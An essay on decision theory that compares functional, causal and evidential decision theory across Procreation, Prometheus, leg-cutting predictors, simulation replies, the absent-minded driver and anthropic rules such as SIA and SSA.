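Schwarz doubts that there is a neutral standard of fairness. A fair problem is one whose outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour, but there is more than one kind of dependence to choose from. Under evidential dependence, EDT agents will often do best in fair problems. Under causal dependence, even Newcomb's problem is unfair, since the payoff also depends on what is already in the box.

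Heighn claims that a critic of CDT could rig the case just as easily by giving everyone a CDT father. FDT agents would then have no children and live happily, while CDT agents would almost certainly not exist. This is wrong, because a CDT father has no children whichever theory his child would have followed, so FDT agents are just as unlikely to exist as CDT agents.

| Father's procedure | FDT agent | CDT agent |
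|---|---|---|
| FDT | exists, has children, $100,000 | exists, has none, $1,000,000 |
| CDT | almost never exists | almost never exists |
| The agent's own | nearly always exists, has children, $100,000 | almost never exists |

If the father's theory is held fixed, the CDT agent never does worse than the FDT agent. The FDT agent does better only when changing the agent's theory also changes the father's, so counting this in favour of FDT gives the agent credit for what her father did. The few CDT agents who exist in Procreation* get $1,000,000 each. Procreation* therefore treats the two theories alike, but it leaves open whether to average over possible agents or existing ones.

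### Is there any choice left?

A commenter on Heighn's post objects to the verdict on Procreation* with "you already exist!" Heighn replies that if you exist and always choose as your father did, you will have children, because he did. Heighn concedes that on this reading Procreation* is "not much of a decision problem anymore".

An act can be inevitable and still be the result of a choice. If the world is deterministic, every act follows from earlier facts, and Yudkowsky and Soares note that this is as true of CDT agents as of FDT agents. Neither has to stop comparing options. A reader of Schwarz's post quotes Soares as saying that all decision-making power comes from the ability to induce contradictions. An algorithm that compares the available acts and outputs the best one makes it contradictory for that algorithm to output a worse one. The title of MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad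 outcomes inconsistent* (2017) expresses the same idea. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which supported the work on FDT.)

Procreation* with perfect dependence goes beyond ordinary determinism, because the agent can deduce what she will do from the fact that she is alive, before she deliberates. This is awkward for an EDT agent, because if she gives having no children a probability of zero, she can't work out what to expect given that act. Yudkowsky and Soares think such an agent ends up doing whatever she is certain she will do, though Schwarz doesn't see why that follows. An FDT agent has less trouble. Fiona is almost certain that she will take one box and that the box is full, but she still doesn't take both, because she thinks the box would probably be empty if her decision function had a different output.

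The deduction is little help to someone who hasn't settled on a decision theory, because "I will have children" is a prediction and doesn't by itself give her a reason to want them. If she thinks it over and has no children, she shows that her father didn't share her procedure, which is logically possible. So she can deliberate as usual. But if the dependence is perfect, as with a perfect leg-cutting predictor, nobody who exists ever gains by refusing.

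### Prometheus

In *You're in Newcomb's Box* (2011), an earlier forum post, a trustworthy being called Omega shows you two boxes with $100 in each. You can take both, or only Box B. Omega tells you that a god named Prometheus created you. Prometheus had a large set of blueprints for human embryos. He created the embryos he expected to grow into people who would take only Box B in this situation, and filed the other blueprints away. His forecasts were very good, though not perfect.

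Giving up $100 is a much smaller sacrifice than having children who make you miserable. If being alive is worth $1,000,000, not counting the money in the boxes, taking one box is the better policy *ex ante* as long as Prometheus is right more than about 50.003% of the time.

As before, whether an FDT agent takes one box depends on whether he computed her decision function or relied on a correlation. The post doesn't specify which he did.

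One commenter, Aris Katsaris, proposed a more extreme version in which Prometheus creates only people he expects to choose horrible self-mutilation over a million dollars, and is right 99.99% of the time. Katsaris would take the money. About 10,000 people would mutilate themselves for every one who chose as he did, but "I already know I'm like me, and I'm the one I'm concerned about." This is the irrelevance claim that omnizoid and Heighn argued over twelve years later. Katsaris can conclude that he is one of Prometheus's rare mistakes because he already knows what he would do, but an undecided person can't yet know whether she is one too, since that depends on what she chooses.

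### Evolution as a creator

The post extends the Prometheus problem to natural selection, which produced you and tends to produce creatures that leave many descendants. If you take one box to please Prometheus, the post argues, you should also try to have as many descendants as you can, even by cheating or violence, because your reproductive success helps to explain why you exist. Its author found this conclusion repugnant and asked readers to refute it.

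Several of them replied that evolution does not model anyone. It contains no computation that resembles your deliberation, and having no children doesn't make it less likely that you were born. Another reader explained why by comparing the argument to the smoking lesion problem. Defying your reproductive drives corresponds to smoking, the genes that incline people to do so correspond to the lesion, and a lower chance of having been born corresponds to the cancer. Your choice may be evidence about your genes, but you had those genes before you chose, so anyone who would smoke in the lesion problem can also defy their reproductive drives.

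A defender of the evolution argument responded by proposing a gene G that affects how people decide whether to reproduce. If G leads you to decide against children, it led your ancestors to decide against them too, and you don't exist. This would make the case more like Newcomb's problem, because G affects the whole decision and not just an urge you can notice and set aside. But a gene that influences many decisions need not make them all the same. Someone in the thread replied that even if you carry such a gene, your ancestors carried it and reproduced anyway.

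Other readers argued that since you exist, your parents must have had children. One of them supposed that people have a 95% chance of choosing as their parents did, and concluded that the 5% who choose differently do better. The post's author replied that the same reasoning would lead you to take both boxes whenever you can see the million.

That point is correct, so an FDT agent can't use this reply. She can still resist evolution on the grounds that it never computed her decision. So she can agree with the critics about evolution and still reject the irrelevance claim.

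She could not resist so easily in another case from the thread. A commenter imagined a planet where conditions stay almost exactly the same for an enormous number of generations and nobody can leave a message for the next one. Your ancestors there would have faced the same choice as you and weighed the same considerations, and the commenter would take the post's reasoning seriously in that case. Another reader noted that none of our ancestors on Earth had heard of this kind of argument, so none of them decided by it. On the unchanging planet, evolution still doesn't model anyone, but your parents and grandparents compute the same decision function as you, so your situation is the same as in Procreation.

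### Is there a fact about which function something computes?

The conclusions so far have depended on whether the father or god in each case computed the agent's decision function. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill argues that there may be no fact about that. His example is a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours does not. If the sign means what it means here, the foreign calculator works out the sum and then reverses its sign. If foreigners use it to mark positive numbers, their calculator computes the same thing as ours in another notation. MacAskill thinks there are only two physical processes here, and which algorithm each one runs depends on how we interpret its output.

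Heighn replies that a calculator's properties can't depend on how people read it. Our calculator turns 2 + 2 into 4 and the foreign one turns it into −4, so they compute different functions. But the foreign calculator must find the ordinary sum before reversing the sign, so both depend on a shared subfunction. A commenter asked why we couldn't equally say that our calculator finds the foreign answer and drops the sign. We could, but that wouldn't undermine FDT, because the two displays vary together on either description. It also doesn't matter whether a father and his daughter reach their decisions in different languages.

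Sharing a subfunction is not enough to establish the right kind of dependence, though. A father and daughter can both add small numbers, but this has no bearing on whether they have children. MacAskill also worries that if a process in the US economy happened to match an FDT agent's algorithm, she would have to suppose that the economy would change along with her decision. The Bentham's Bulldog essay raises a similar problem about people who resemble you without being copies, such as a brother. To handle these cases, an FDT agent needs a measure of how alike two procedures are. If she measures only how often their outputs agree, she is relying on the kind of correlation she ignores in the lesion problem, and according to the essay, no other measure is plausible. This problem is worse for Procreation than for Prometheus, because a god could in principle run a faithful model of you, while your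 father was a different person who followed the same theory with different beliefs.

MacAskill's other objection is that a tiny physical change can reverse an FDT agent's choice. He imagines a physical process that, like the lesion, inclines people to take one box and also leads to money being in the box. The process then changes in tiny steps until it is a full predictor. An FDT agent takes both boxes at the beginning and one box at the end, so her choice must switch at some step. Heighn replies that becoming more like an agent makes no difference unless the process also comes to compute her function. Tiny changes can matter anyway, as when a predictor's accuracy falls just below the level at which taking one box pays.

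The comparison with accuracy doesn't work. At the break-even accuracy the two acts are worth the same, so switching from one to the other there makes little difference to the expected payoff. But with the accuracy fixed at 99% and the payoffs of Newcomb's problem, an FDT agent prefers both boxes by $1,000 if she thinks the process merely correlates with her choice, and prefers one box by $979,000 if she thinks it computes her function. Uncertainty can smooth out this jump. She takes one box once she gives more than about a 0.1% probability to the process computing her function, and near that probability she is almost indifferent. This helps only if there is a fact about whether the process computes her function, and MacAskill denies that there is.

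The Bentham's Bulldog essay compares two predictors that always make the same predictions, one by checking for a gene and the other by running a simulation. It seems absurd to take both boxes with one predictor and a single box with the other. An FDT agent can reply that if the simulation would match the gene whatever she concluded, then it isn't following her reasoning, and she should take both boxes with either predictor. But then she can't tell whether a prediction depends on her decision just by learning that the predictor is accurate and uses something called a simulation. She has to know what the simulation would have shown if her decision function had a different output.

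### Supposing that a function had a different output

The output of a decision function is a mathematical fact, like the sum of 6288 and 1048. So an FDT agent who asks what would follow if its decision function had a different output is supposing a mathematical falsehood. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this, and say that FDT's main drawback compared with CDT is the lack of a satisfactory account of such reasoning.

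Schwarz thinks the drawback is serious. When mathematicians suppose something false in order to refute it, they accept whatever follows, including contradictions. By that standard, if your function had the output "no children", you would both exist and not exist, and any other contradiction would follow too. Schwarz also argues that an agent who makes the supposition presumably remains certain of elementary arithmetic, which may entail that the supposition is false. Her probabilities would then be inconsistent. Finally, he asks whether FDT's outputs for other problems would stay the same if its output for one problem were different. If they would change, an FDT agent might choose an act because of the benefits of a different act in a different problem.

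Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably contradictory. An FDT agent also only has to answer narrow questions, such as how a predictor's forecast would change, and people seem to answer those fairly well. The comparison with mathematicians is most convincing while the agent is still deliberating, because she doesn't yet know which output is impossible, and less convincing for Fiona, who is nearly certain of her output.

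They also argue that CDT agents imagine an unchanged decision function producing a different act, which is just as impossible. Schwarz denies this, arguing that a CDT agent who asks what would happen if she took one box can imagine that her decision function leads her to do so.

Schwarz wonders why an FDT agent doesn't suppose something more ordinary, such as "I am the kind of agent who chooses this act in this problem". That might be false, but it isn't a mathematical falsehood. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar idea, in which the agent imagines using a different decision function. They reject it because the predictor forecasts the function the agent actually uses, so the agent would still have to imagine that function behaving differently. But if the predictor examines whichever agent is present, it would have examined the different agent and made a different forecast. The objection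 applies better to cases involving a twin or a father, who would still use the old function.

Schwarz's substitute treats Prometheus and Procreation differently. If you were the kind of person who takes both boxes, your blueprint would have been different and Prometheus would probably have filed it away. But if you were the kind of person who has no children, your father would still have followed FDT and had you, unless you inherited your inclination from him. In that case, the inclination works like the lesion. So someone facing Omega's boxes can see how her existence depended on her disposition without supposing anything mathematically impossible. She won't take just Box B for that reason, though, unless she sets aside her knowledge that Prometheus has already created her.

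## Whether an agent can know it is not the predictor's model

If an agent who faces Omega's boxes doesn't know that Prometheus has already created her, she has no knowledge of her creation to set aside. Suppose Prometheus made his forecasts by simulating each blueprint and showing the simulated person two boxes. The simulated person remembers a childhood, sees $100 in each box, and hears that Prometheus created her. If the physical person has no further evidence, neither can tell whether she is the physical person or the simulation.

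Heighn's remark that your procedure also decides in the predictor's head suggests the simulation reply, but Heighn used it to argue for subjunctive dependence. An FDT agent thinks of herself as settling both the forecast and her own act. On the simulation reply, she is either the model, whose choice causally determines whether the predictor creates someone, or the created person, whose choice determines what happens to her legs. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) draw this contrast in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* and credit the simulation reply to several earlier writers, including the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in 2005.

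A CDT agent can therefore use the reply and still hold that only an act's effects give reasons for or against it. In Newcomb's problem, if she thinks it equally likely that she is the model or the real agent, taking one box has a 50% chance of causing the predictor to add $1,000,000 and a 50% chance of costing her $1,000. She should take one box, which is better by $499,500 on average.

The commenter on omnizoid's last post who doubted that an agent can be sure she exists thinks this doubt is a large part of the disagreement. The commenter says it undermines omnizoid's argument if you also value existence in the real world. This condition about values matters as much as the agent's uncertainty.

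### The leg-cutting case with one simulation

As before, let a life with legs be worth 100, a life without them 40, and never existing 0. The predictor runs one perfect simulation of each candidate and creates her if the simulated candidate cuts. Suppose also that the agent can randomise, say by rolling a die, and that the simulated die and the real one land independently. If she cuts with probability *q*, the predictor creates her with probability *q*, and she then cuts with probability *q* again. *Ex ante*, this policy is worth

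*q* × [40*q* + 100(1 − *q*)] = 100*q* − 60*q*²

Always cutting is worth 40. The best policy, cutting with probability 5/6, is worth about 41.7. She could follow it by rolling a die and keeping her legs only on a six. Her best outcome is that the model cuts because the simulated die shows one to five, and she keeps her legs because the real die shows a six.

Now take a CDT agent who expects to follow this policy and doesn't know whether she is the model. For each candidate there is one model and, on average, *q* created people. If she counts them all equally, as the self-indication assumption recommends, the probability that she is the model is 1/(1 + *q*). With *q* at 5/6, that is 6/11. If she is the model, cutting brings about a life worth 50 on average, because the created person will cut five times in six. Her options are worth:

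cut: 6/11 × 50 + 5/11 × 40 ≈ 45.5

keep: 6/11 × 0 + 5/11 × 100 ≈ 45.5

She is indifferent, so she is willing to let the die decide. For other values of *q*, the advantage of cutting over keeping is (100 − 120*q*)/(1 + *q*). This is positive when *q* is below 5/6, so if she expected to cut less often than that, she would want to cut. It is negative when *q* is above 5/6, so if she expected to cut more often, she would want to keep her legs. So the only policy she can stick to is also the best one *ex ante*.

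This somewhat helps Heighn, because a CDT agent now has a reason to cut. But it doesn't support always cutting. An FDT agent with a die would also keep her legs one time in six. Always cutting is the best policy only if a life without legs is worth at least half as much as a life with them. Prometheus asks people to give up just $100, so the corresponding condition easily holds in his case, and a CDT agent who might be his model should always take one box.

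The simulation doesn't have to be perfect. A predictor who simulates the candidate 98% of the time and otherwise tosses a coin is right 99% of the time about anyone whose choice is settled. Against this predictor, the best probability of cutting is about 0.828, which gives an expected value of 41.3. A CDT agent who counts in the same way is indifferent at that probability.

But she does need the die. Without it, a CDT agent who expects to cut thinks she is equally likely to be the model or the created person. Cutting is then worth 40 and keeping her legs is worth 50, so she changes her mind. If she expects to keep her legs, she concludes that she must be the model, because a perfect predictor never creates people who keep their legs, and so cutting is better. Always cutting is the best policy for someone who can't randomise, but a CDT agent can't settle on it.

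### The absent-minded driver

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a driver with the same problem. He is sitting in a bar, planning his drive home. The second exit off the highway takes him home, which is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and if he passes both he spends the night in a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed the other.

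| | The driver | The leg-cutting case |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | exit: 0 | the model keeps her legs, so nobody is created: 0 |
| Second choice | exit: 4 | the created person keeps her legs: 100 |
| Second choice | continue: 1 | the created person cuts: 40 |

If he can't randomise, his best plan is to continue both times, for a payoff of 1. But when he gets to an exit, he thinks there is a 50% chance that it is the second one, so leaving the highway is worth 2 on average. He now wants to abandon the plan, although he always knew that he would reach an exit and his preferences haven't changed.

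If the driver can randomise and continues with probability *p*, his plan is worth 4*p* − 3*p*², which is highest at 4/3, when *p* is 2/3. He then reaches the second exit two-thirds as often as the first, so at any exit he assigns probability 3/5 to being at the first. Leaving the highway and continuing are both worth 8/5 at that point, so he has no reason to change his plan. Arbital's *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma*, an online encyclopedia entry, treats the case as a relative of Newcomb's problem, even though nobody is predicting what he will do, because his poor memory correlates his two choices.

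His indifference and the figure of 8/5 both depend on the assumption that he is choosing only what to do at this exit and will follow the original plan at any later one. If he instead assumes that he will do the same thing at later exits as he does now, the only plan he can stick to is to leave with probability 5/9. The same assumption in the leg-cutting case gives a 5/9 probability of cutting, with an *ex ante* value of 37.0, which is worse than always cutting.

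Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) argue in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that planning and acting involve different considerations but create no paradox. In their view, the driver can decide only what he does at his current exit. They add in *The Forgetful Passenger* (1997) that the best decision at the planning stage is also optimal at the time of action. *Remarks on the absentminded driver* (2003) reaches a similar diagnosis. Piccione and Rubinstein survey such replies in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997) and are not persuaded that this is the only reasonable view. They ask why the driver should treat a change of mind as a one-off when he may soon face identical circumstances.

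A CDT agent can answer that a forgotten change of mind doesn't cause another one. This answer is even easier to accept in the leg-cutting case, where the model's deliberation leaves no trace in the created person and each has her own die. Someone who thinks correlations can give reasons will find the answer less satisfying.

The result also depends on how the agent counts. Piccione and Rubinstein consider an alternative in which the driver divides the probability of each complete trip equally among the exits he reaches on that trip. An agent in the leg-cutting case who reasons this way is indifferent when she cuts with probability 0.88. That policy is worth 41.5, slightly less than the best policy.

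### Extending the result to other predictors

Piccione and Rubinstein proved that a forgetful agent never has a reason to depart from a plan that is best *ex ante* if he controls only his present act and counts each occasion in proportion to how often it arises. Cooper and colleagues investigate how far this result extends to problems with predictors and twins who aren't exact copies of the agent. They describe each predictor or twin by a dependence function, which takes the agent's policy and gives the probabilities of the other party's actions. The function for the perfect simulation in the leg-cutting case leaves *q* unchanged, and the function for the 99% accurate predictor turns *q* into 0.98*q* + 0.01.

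The leg-cutting case is the easiest way to see why the result holds. The CDT agent compares her acts by the sign of 100 − 120*q*, which is the derivative of the *ex ante* value, 100*q* − 60*q*². In general, the strength of her reason for an act is proportional to how quickly the *ex ante* value would rise if she moved her policy slightly towards that act. At the best policy, no such move would raise the value, so she has no reason to change.

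What Cooper and colleagues can prove depends on the dependence function:

| Dependence function | Result |
|---|---|
| A polynomial that one can write with only non-negative coefficients | A fixed number of simulations reproduces it exactly, and a CDT agent can stick to any policy that is best *ex ante* |
| Continuous | Simulations can approximate it as closely as one likes, and some sequence of policies that CDT agents can stick to approaches the best ones |
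| Differentiable | Simulations can reproduce the effects of small changes in policy, which is enough for the best policies to be stable |
| Discontinuous | No theory of self-locating belief that meets two modest conditions works in every case |

One of their examples is a prisoner's dilemma between Dorothea and her twin Theodora. Theodora decides twice, with a drug that erases her memory in between, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. If Dorothea cooperates with probability *p*, Theodora cooperates on each occasion with probability 1/6 + 2*p*² − (4/3)*p*³. She would behave the same way if, on each occasion, she simulated Dorothea three times, did what most of the simulations did with probability 5/6, and otherwise did the opposite. Dorothea can therefore reason as if there were six simulations and one real Dorothea, and assign probability 6/7 to being a simulation.

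Her best policy is to cooperate with probability about 0.88, and as a CDT agent she can stick to it. But she can also stick to always defecting, or to cooperating with probability about 0.36, which is the worst policy available. The proof shows only that the best policy is stable, not that a CDT agent will find it.

The same thing happens in Bomb. Suppose that the predictor's model also sees a bomb in Left, and that a life is worth $1,000,000, as Heighn assumes. A CDT agent who expects to take Right thinks she is equally likely to be the model or the real person. Switching to Left would save $100 if she is the model and cost her $999,900 if she is the person, so she stays with Right. If she expects to take Left, she is almost certain she is the model, because the real person would hardly ever see a bomb, so she stays with Left. The simulation reply can therefore justify taking Left to someone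 who already expects to take it, but it gives MacAskill no reason to stop paying the $100. The leg-cutting case has only one stable policy, so this problem doesn't arise there.

Running more simulations doesn't help. If the predictor ran a thousand and consulted one at random, the agent would be nearly certain that she was a model, but her choice as a model would have only a one in a thousand chance of making a difference. These effects cancel, so she would still cut with probability 5/6.

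Cooper and colleagues also assume that each party randomises independently. To show that they need this assumption, they describe a case in which an agent can pay $1 to open one of two boxes. The predictor simulates her and puts $3 in the box that the simulation doesn't choose, or in a random box if the simulation chooses neither. If she and the simulation can't randomise independently, her best policy is to open neither box. But whatever she believes about the simulation, one of the boxes seems at least 50% likely to contain the $3, so she prefers to pay as long as she gives some probability to being the real agent.

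### Predictors that run no model

All of this is straightforward if the predictor runs a simulation and the agent can't rule out being part of it, but either condition can fail. Cooper and colleagues mention twins in a prisoner's dilemma who wear differently coloured shoes. If each knows the colour of her own shoes and her twin's, neither thinks she might be the other, so a CDT agent defects. Likewise, if the leg-cutting predictor always puts its models in a blue room, someone in a red room who knows this can be sure the predictor has created her.

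To cover such cases, Cooper and colleagues propose a rule for self-locating beliefs called generalised generalised thirding. (Generalised thirding is their name for counting instances as the CDT agent did above.) Under the new rule, an agent can give some probability to being anything whose behaviour depends on her policy. She weights each one by how often it acts and how strongly its behaviour responds to small changes in her policy. She also needs a rule for translating her act into its act. With the 99% accurate predictor, she can reason that if she "is" the forecast, cutting gives the candidate a 99% chance of being created and keeping gives a 1% chance. She is then indifferent when she cuts with probability 0.828, whether or not the predictor simulates anything.

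Cooper and colleagues prove that if the dependence function is differentiable, a CDT agent with these beliefs can stick to any policy that is best *ex ante*. Where their simulation models also apply, the two approaches allow exactly the same policies.

This is a real mathematical extension of the earlier result, but it is less convincing as an account of what to believe. Cooper and colleagues suggest that perhaps you should identify with something based only on how it behaves or functions, so you should treat a prediction that always matches your act as a copy of yourself. But they also say they are looking for beliefs that justify good policies, and they measure a policy by its *ex ante* value. omnizoid denies that this is the right measure for an agent who already exists, and so has no reason to adopt beliefs chosen to fit it.

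The rule also counts kinds of dependence that FDT doesn't, because the *ex ante* values that Cooper and colleagues use are evidential and leave the source of the dependence open. Suppose a predictor reads the agent's genes at birth. Her policy is evidence about her genes, so there is a dependence function. If that function is differentiable, she should give some probability to being the reading of her own DNA, and could then take one box for its effects. An FDT agent would take both boxes, because the genes don't compute her decision. A CDT agent would also take both if she ignores the possibility of being the prediction and could have bound herself only after birth.

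Discontinuous predictors cause a different problem. Suppose the leg-cutting predictor reads the agent's source code and creates her only if she is *certain* to cut. Always cutting is then the best policy as long as a life without legs is worth more than nothing. Now suppose a CDT agent expects to cut and assigns a fixed probability *c* to being the created person. Even if she completely controls the predictor's decision when she is not that person, she prefers to keep her legs whenever a life without them is worth less than 100*c*. If *c* is one half, for instance, she would keep her legs if a life without them were worth 40.

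Cooper and colleagues prove the stronger result that, in one decision problem, no theory of self-locating belief that meets two conditions lets a CDT agent stick to the best policy. First, the theory must give some probability to being any exact copy of the agent that might exist, and treat her act as making the copy's matching act more likely. Second, it must give no probability to being in a situation that can't arise under her policy. Both conditions are hard to reject. An FDT agent doesn't face this obstacle, because she compares whole policies and can see that only certain cutters get created.

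### Models that feel nothing

You might also rule out being the model on the grounds that you know you have experiences and the model has none. A predictor could perhaps work out what you would do without producing any experiences.

A defender of the simulation reply can point out that an accurate model has to reach the same decision as you. If noticing your own experiences leads you to keep your legs, the model has to include something that plays the same role. It would produce the sentence "I am conscious, so the predictor has already created me" and then keep its legs too.

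This shows that being disposed to act on the argument from consciousness is bad if you want a predictor to create you, but not that the argument gives you a false belief. If the model has no experiences, nobody is mistaken when it produces the sentence, and everyone who has the experience is a created person. The defender must also claim that evidence consists only of information that a procedure can process, which the model would share. This claim is close to the functional view that Cooper and colleagues suggest, and people who think experience is itself evidence will reject it.

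An agent may be unsure whether the model has experiences like hers. Let *r* be the probability she assigns, before counting instances, that it does. If she counts instances as she did earlier, she is indifferent when she cuts with probability 5*r*/(3 + 3*r*).

| Probability that the model has her evidence | Probability of cutting | *Ex ante* value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 41.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 37.0 |
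| 0.2 | 0.28 | 23.1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, a perfect predictor never creates her. An FDT agent would cut with probability 5/6 in every row, because the model computes her decision function whether or not it feels anything. So a CDT agent who relies on the simulation reply, unlike an FDT agent, needs a view about consciousness to decide what to do with the saw.

### Models that care only about themselves

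The calculations so far assumed that the model wants the created person to have a good life. The driver has a reason to care where he ends up because he will sleep there, but a model may stop existing as soon as the forecast is complete. If it cares only about what happens to itself, it gains nothing by getting the predictor to create someone else. And if the simulation is detailed enough for the model to feel the pain of having its legs sawn off, it has a reason to keep them.

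A CDT agent with values like these should keep her legs however likely it is that she is the model. If she is the model, neither act benefits her, and if she is the created person, keeping her legs makes her better off by 60. The same goes for Newcomb's problem, where a selfish model would never get to spend the million.

An EDT agent with the same selfish values reaches a different conclusion. Suppose that being the model is worth 0 to her and that she can't randomise. If she cuts, there is one model and one created person, so she has a 50% chance of being the person, and her expected payoff is 20. If she keeps her legs, the predictor creates nobody, so she must be the model, and she gets 0. She therefore has a selfish reason to cut, because cutting is evidence that she is the created person. If she were already certain that the predictor had created her, she would keep her legs.

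*Simulation argument meets decision theory*, a forum post by pallas, describes a case where this kind of reasoning looks less attractive. An agent can press a button that creates a thousand simulated copies of her, each facing what looks like the same choice. The original gets $10 for pressing and $9 for not pressing. A copy gets $2 for pressing and $1 for not pressing, and its button creates no copies. Each of them cares only about her own money, and they all choose alike.

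Whoever she is, pressing the button gets her $1 more. But if she presses it, she is almost certainly one of the copies and can expect about $2.01. If she doesn't, there are no copies, so she must be the original and gets $9. One commenter objects that pressing lowers her expectations only by changing what she knows and doesn't make anyone who presses worse off. The commenter compares pressing to erasing the evidence for global warming from everyone's minds, which would make people less likely to expect a catastrophe without making one less likely to happen. A CDT agent can say something similar about the selfish EDT agent who cuts. If she is the model, cutting won't turn her into the created person, and if she is the created person, she loses her legs.

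Another commenter on the post notes that if the copies' winnings went to the original, each of them would face a version of the absent-minded driver's problem. Similarly, in the leg-cutting case, even an agent who has no idea whether she is the model has a causal reason to cut only if she cares, as the model, about the life of the person the predictor would create.

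## What existing tells an agent about how many others exist

An agent can have no reason to increase the number of people like her and still need to know what that number is. Someone who wonders whether she is the predictor's model needs to know it. She got a probability of 6/11 by counting every instance equally, as the self-indication assumption (SIA) recommends, and other ways of counting give other answers. The claim by omnizoid that existing agents don't care about the rest of their reference class is about what an agent should promote, and it doesn't settle what she should infer.

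### Three rules and ten rooms

Suppose a machine tosses a fair coin in an otherwise empty building. If the coin lands heads, the machine creates one person, in room 1. If it lands tails, the machine creates ten people, one in each of rooms 1 to 10. Each person knows the set-up but can't see her room number at first. When she wakes up, how confident should she be that the coin landed tails? How confident should she be if she then learns that she is in room 1?

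A forum post, *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024), defines the three main rules for answering such questions. Let P(*w*) be the probability of a possible world *w* before the agent takes her own existence into account. Let N(*w*) be the number of observers in *w* who have exactly her evidence, and R(*w*) the number of observers in *w* who belong to her reference class. Each rule gives every world a weight, and dividing the weights by their total turns them into probabilities:

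SIA: P(*w*) × N(*w*)

SSA with a wide reference class: P(*w*) × N(*w*)/R(*w*)

SSA with the minimal reference class: P(*w*) if N(*w*) is at least 1, and otherwise 0

The third rule is a special case of the second. If the class includes only observers with exactly the agent's evidence, N and R are equal, so the fraction is 1 in every world that contains such an observer.

When the person in the building wakes, N is 1 on heads and 10 on tails. SIA therefore makes tails ten times as likely as heads, so the probability of tails is 10/11. If the wide class is everyone in the building, R equals N either way, so both versions of SSA leave tails at 1/2.

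Once she learns that she is in room 1, N is 1 in both worlds, so SIA now gives them equal weight. Under SSA with the wide class, R is still 10 on tails, because the class includes the people in the other rooms. Tails therefore has a tenth of the weight of heads, and the probability of heads rises to 10/11. With the minimal class, the probability of heads stays at 1/2.

| Rule | Probability of heads on waking | Probability of heads in room 1 |
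|---|---|---|
| SIA | 1/11 | 1/2 |
| SSA, wide class | 1/2 | 10/11 |
| SSA, minimal class | 1/2 | 1/2 |

### How likely were you to exist?

The same post traces the disagreement between SIA and wide SSA to an odd question, how likely you were to exist at all. The probability of your evidence in a given world is the probability that you exist there, multiplied by the probability that, if you do, you are one of the observers with that evidence. Both rules set the second probability to N/R, the number of observers with your evidence divided by the number in the reference class. Supporters of SSA set the first to 1 because they think you were bound to exist in any world suited to producing you. Supporters of SIA make it proportional to R because they think a world with more observers was more likely to include you. R then cancels out, leaving a result proportional to N, so SIA gives the same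 answers whatever the reference class.

The fraction N/R is easiest to defend when everyone agrees on how many observers there are. In *Paradoxes of the Self-Sampling Assumption* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a dungeon of a hundred prisoners, ninety in cells that are blue on the outside and ten in cells that are red. If every prisoner reasons as if chosen at random from the hundred and bets that their cell is blue, ninety of them win.

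Science seems to need this kind of reasoning too. A large enough universe contains observers who make almost any given observation by accident or through delusion. If we learned from a measurement only that somebody somewhere made it, we would learn almost nothing about such a universe. Neal (2006) notes in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* that these "freak observers" might appear to force us to accept SSA if any empirical evidence is to count. Under SSA, a measurement favours theories on which a large share of observers get the same result. But SIA also favours those theories if their rivals imply the same total number of observers, so this is mainly an argument against the minimal class.

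omnizoid defends SIA in *The Extremely Simple Explanation of the Self-Indication Assumption*. The argument is that the relative odds of your being one person or another don't depend on whether some third person exists. Compare being in room 1 after heads with being in room 7 after tails. If those were the only two people the machine might have created, the two possibilities would be equally likely, and on this principle the people in the other rooms make no difference. The same goes for every other pair. There are eleven equally likely possibilities, ten of them with tails.

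Someone who accepts SSA will reject the principle. Under SSA, tails has a probability of 1/2 however many people it produces, and that probability is divided among them, so each additional person lowers the probability of being in room 7. The principle makes SIA look natural, but it comes close to assuming what SSA's supporters deny.

Bostrom's case of the presumptuous philosopher illustrates a notorious consequence of SIA. Physicists have two theories left, one with a trillion trillion observers in the universe and the other with a trillion times as many. A philosopher tells them not to bother with the experiment that would decide between them, because the second theory is already about a trillion times more likely. Adelstein (2024), in *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed*, accepts this as ordinary learning from the evidence that one exists, but adds that nobody should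 be fully certain of SIA, so even its supporters should take the experiment seriously. This uncertainty makes the philosopher less stubborn in practice but does not change what SIA implies.

### Who belongs in the class?

With the minimal class, the number of people never shifts the probability of a fair coin by itself, and there is no need to decide who else to include. Bostrom still rejects it in his book's next chapter, *Observation Selection Theory*. He imagines two equally likely theories about the people in three rooms. In the first, two have black beards and one has a white beard. In the second, one has a black beard and two have white beards. A man who sees that his beard is black should give the first theory a probability of 2/3. But someone has a black beard under both theories, so with the minimal class his probability stays at 1/2.

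The minimal class can also make an agent's beliefs drift in a predictable direction, which Adelstein compares to "heads I win, tails we're even". When the person in the building wakes, she gives a probability of 9/20 to being in a room other than room 1, which would prove that the coin landed tails. She gives 11/20 to being in room 1, in which case the minimal class would leave the probability of tails at 1/2. On average, she therefore expects to give tails a probability of 29/40 after seeing her room number, although she gives it only 1/2 now.

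She could avoid the drift by starting from her beliefs on waking and ruling out the rooms she isn't in. *Is God's coin toss with equal numbers a counterexample to mrcSSA?*, another forum post, defends the minimal class in roughly this way. In its example, the same number of people wake in white rooms however the coin lands, and the coin determines only how many of them have red jackets. Before anyone sees her own jacket, the minimal class already contains everyone in a white room, so the rule gives the same results as a wider class. But the same method gives heads a probability of 10/11 in room 1, so although it lets the minimal class take account of labels, it loses the answer of 1/2 that made the class attractive.

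Bostrom seeks a middle position. He applies SSA to observer-moments, brief stretches of an observer's life, and lets the reference class differ from one moment to the next. Someone who has just learned that she is in room 1 may then exclude from her class both the people in other rooms and her own earlier self. Her probability for heads then stays at 1/2. Bostrom argues that she need not reach this number by updating her earlier beliefs, because she has gained one piece of information and lost another, namely that she is someone who doesn't know her room number.

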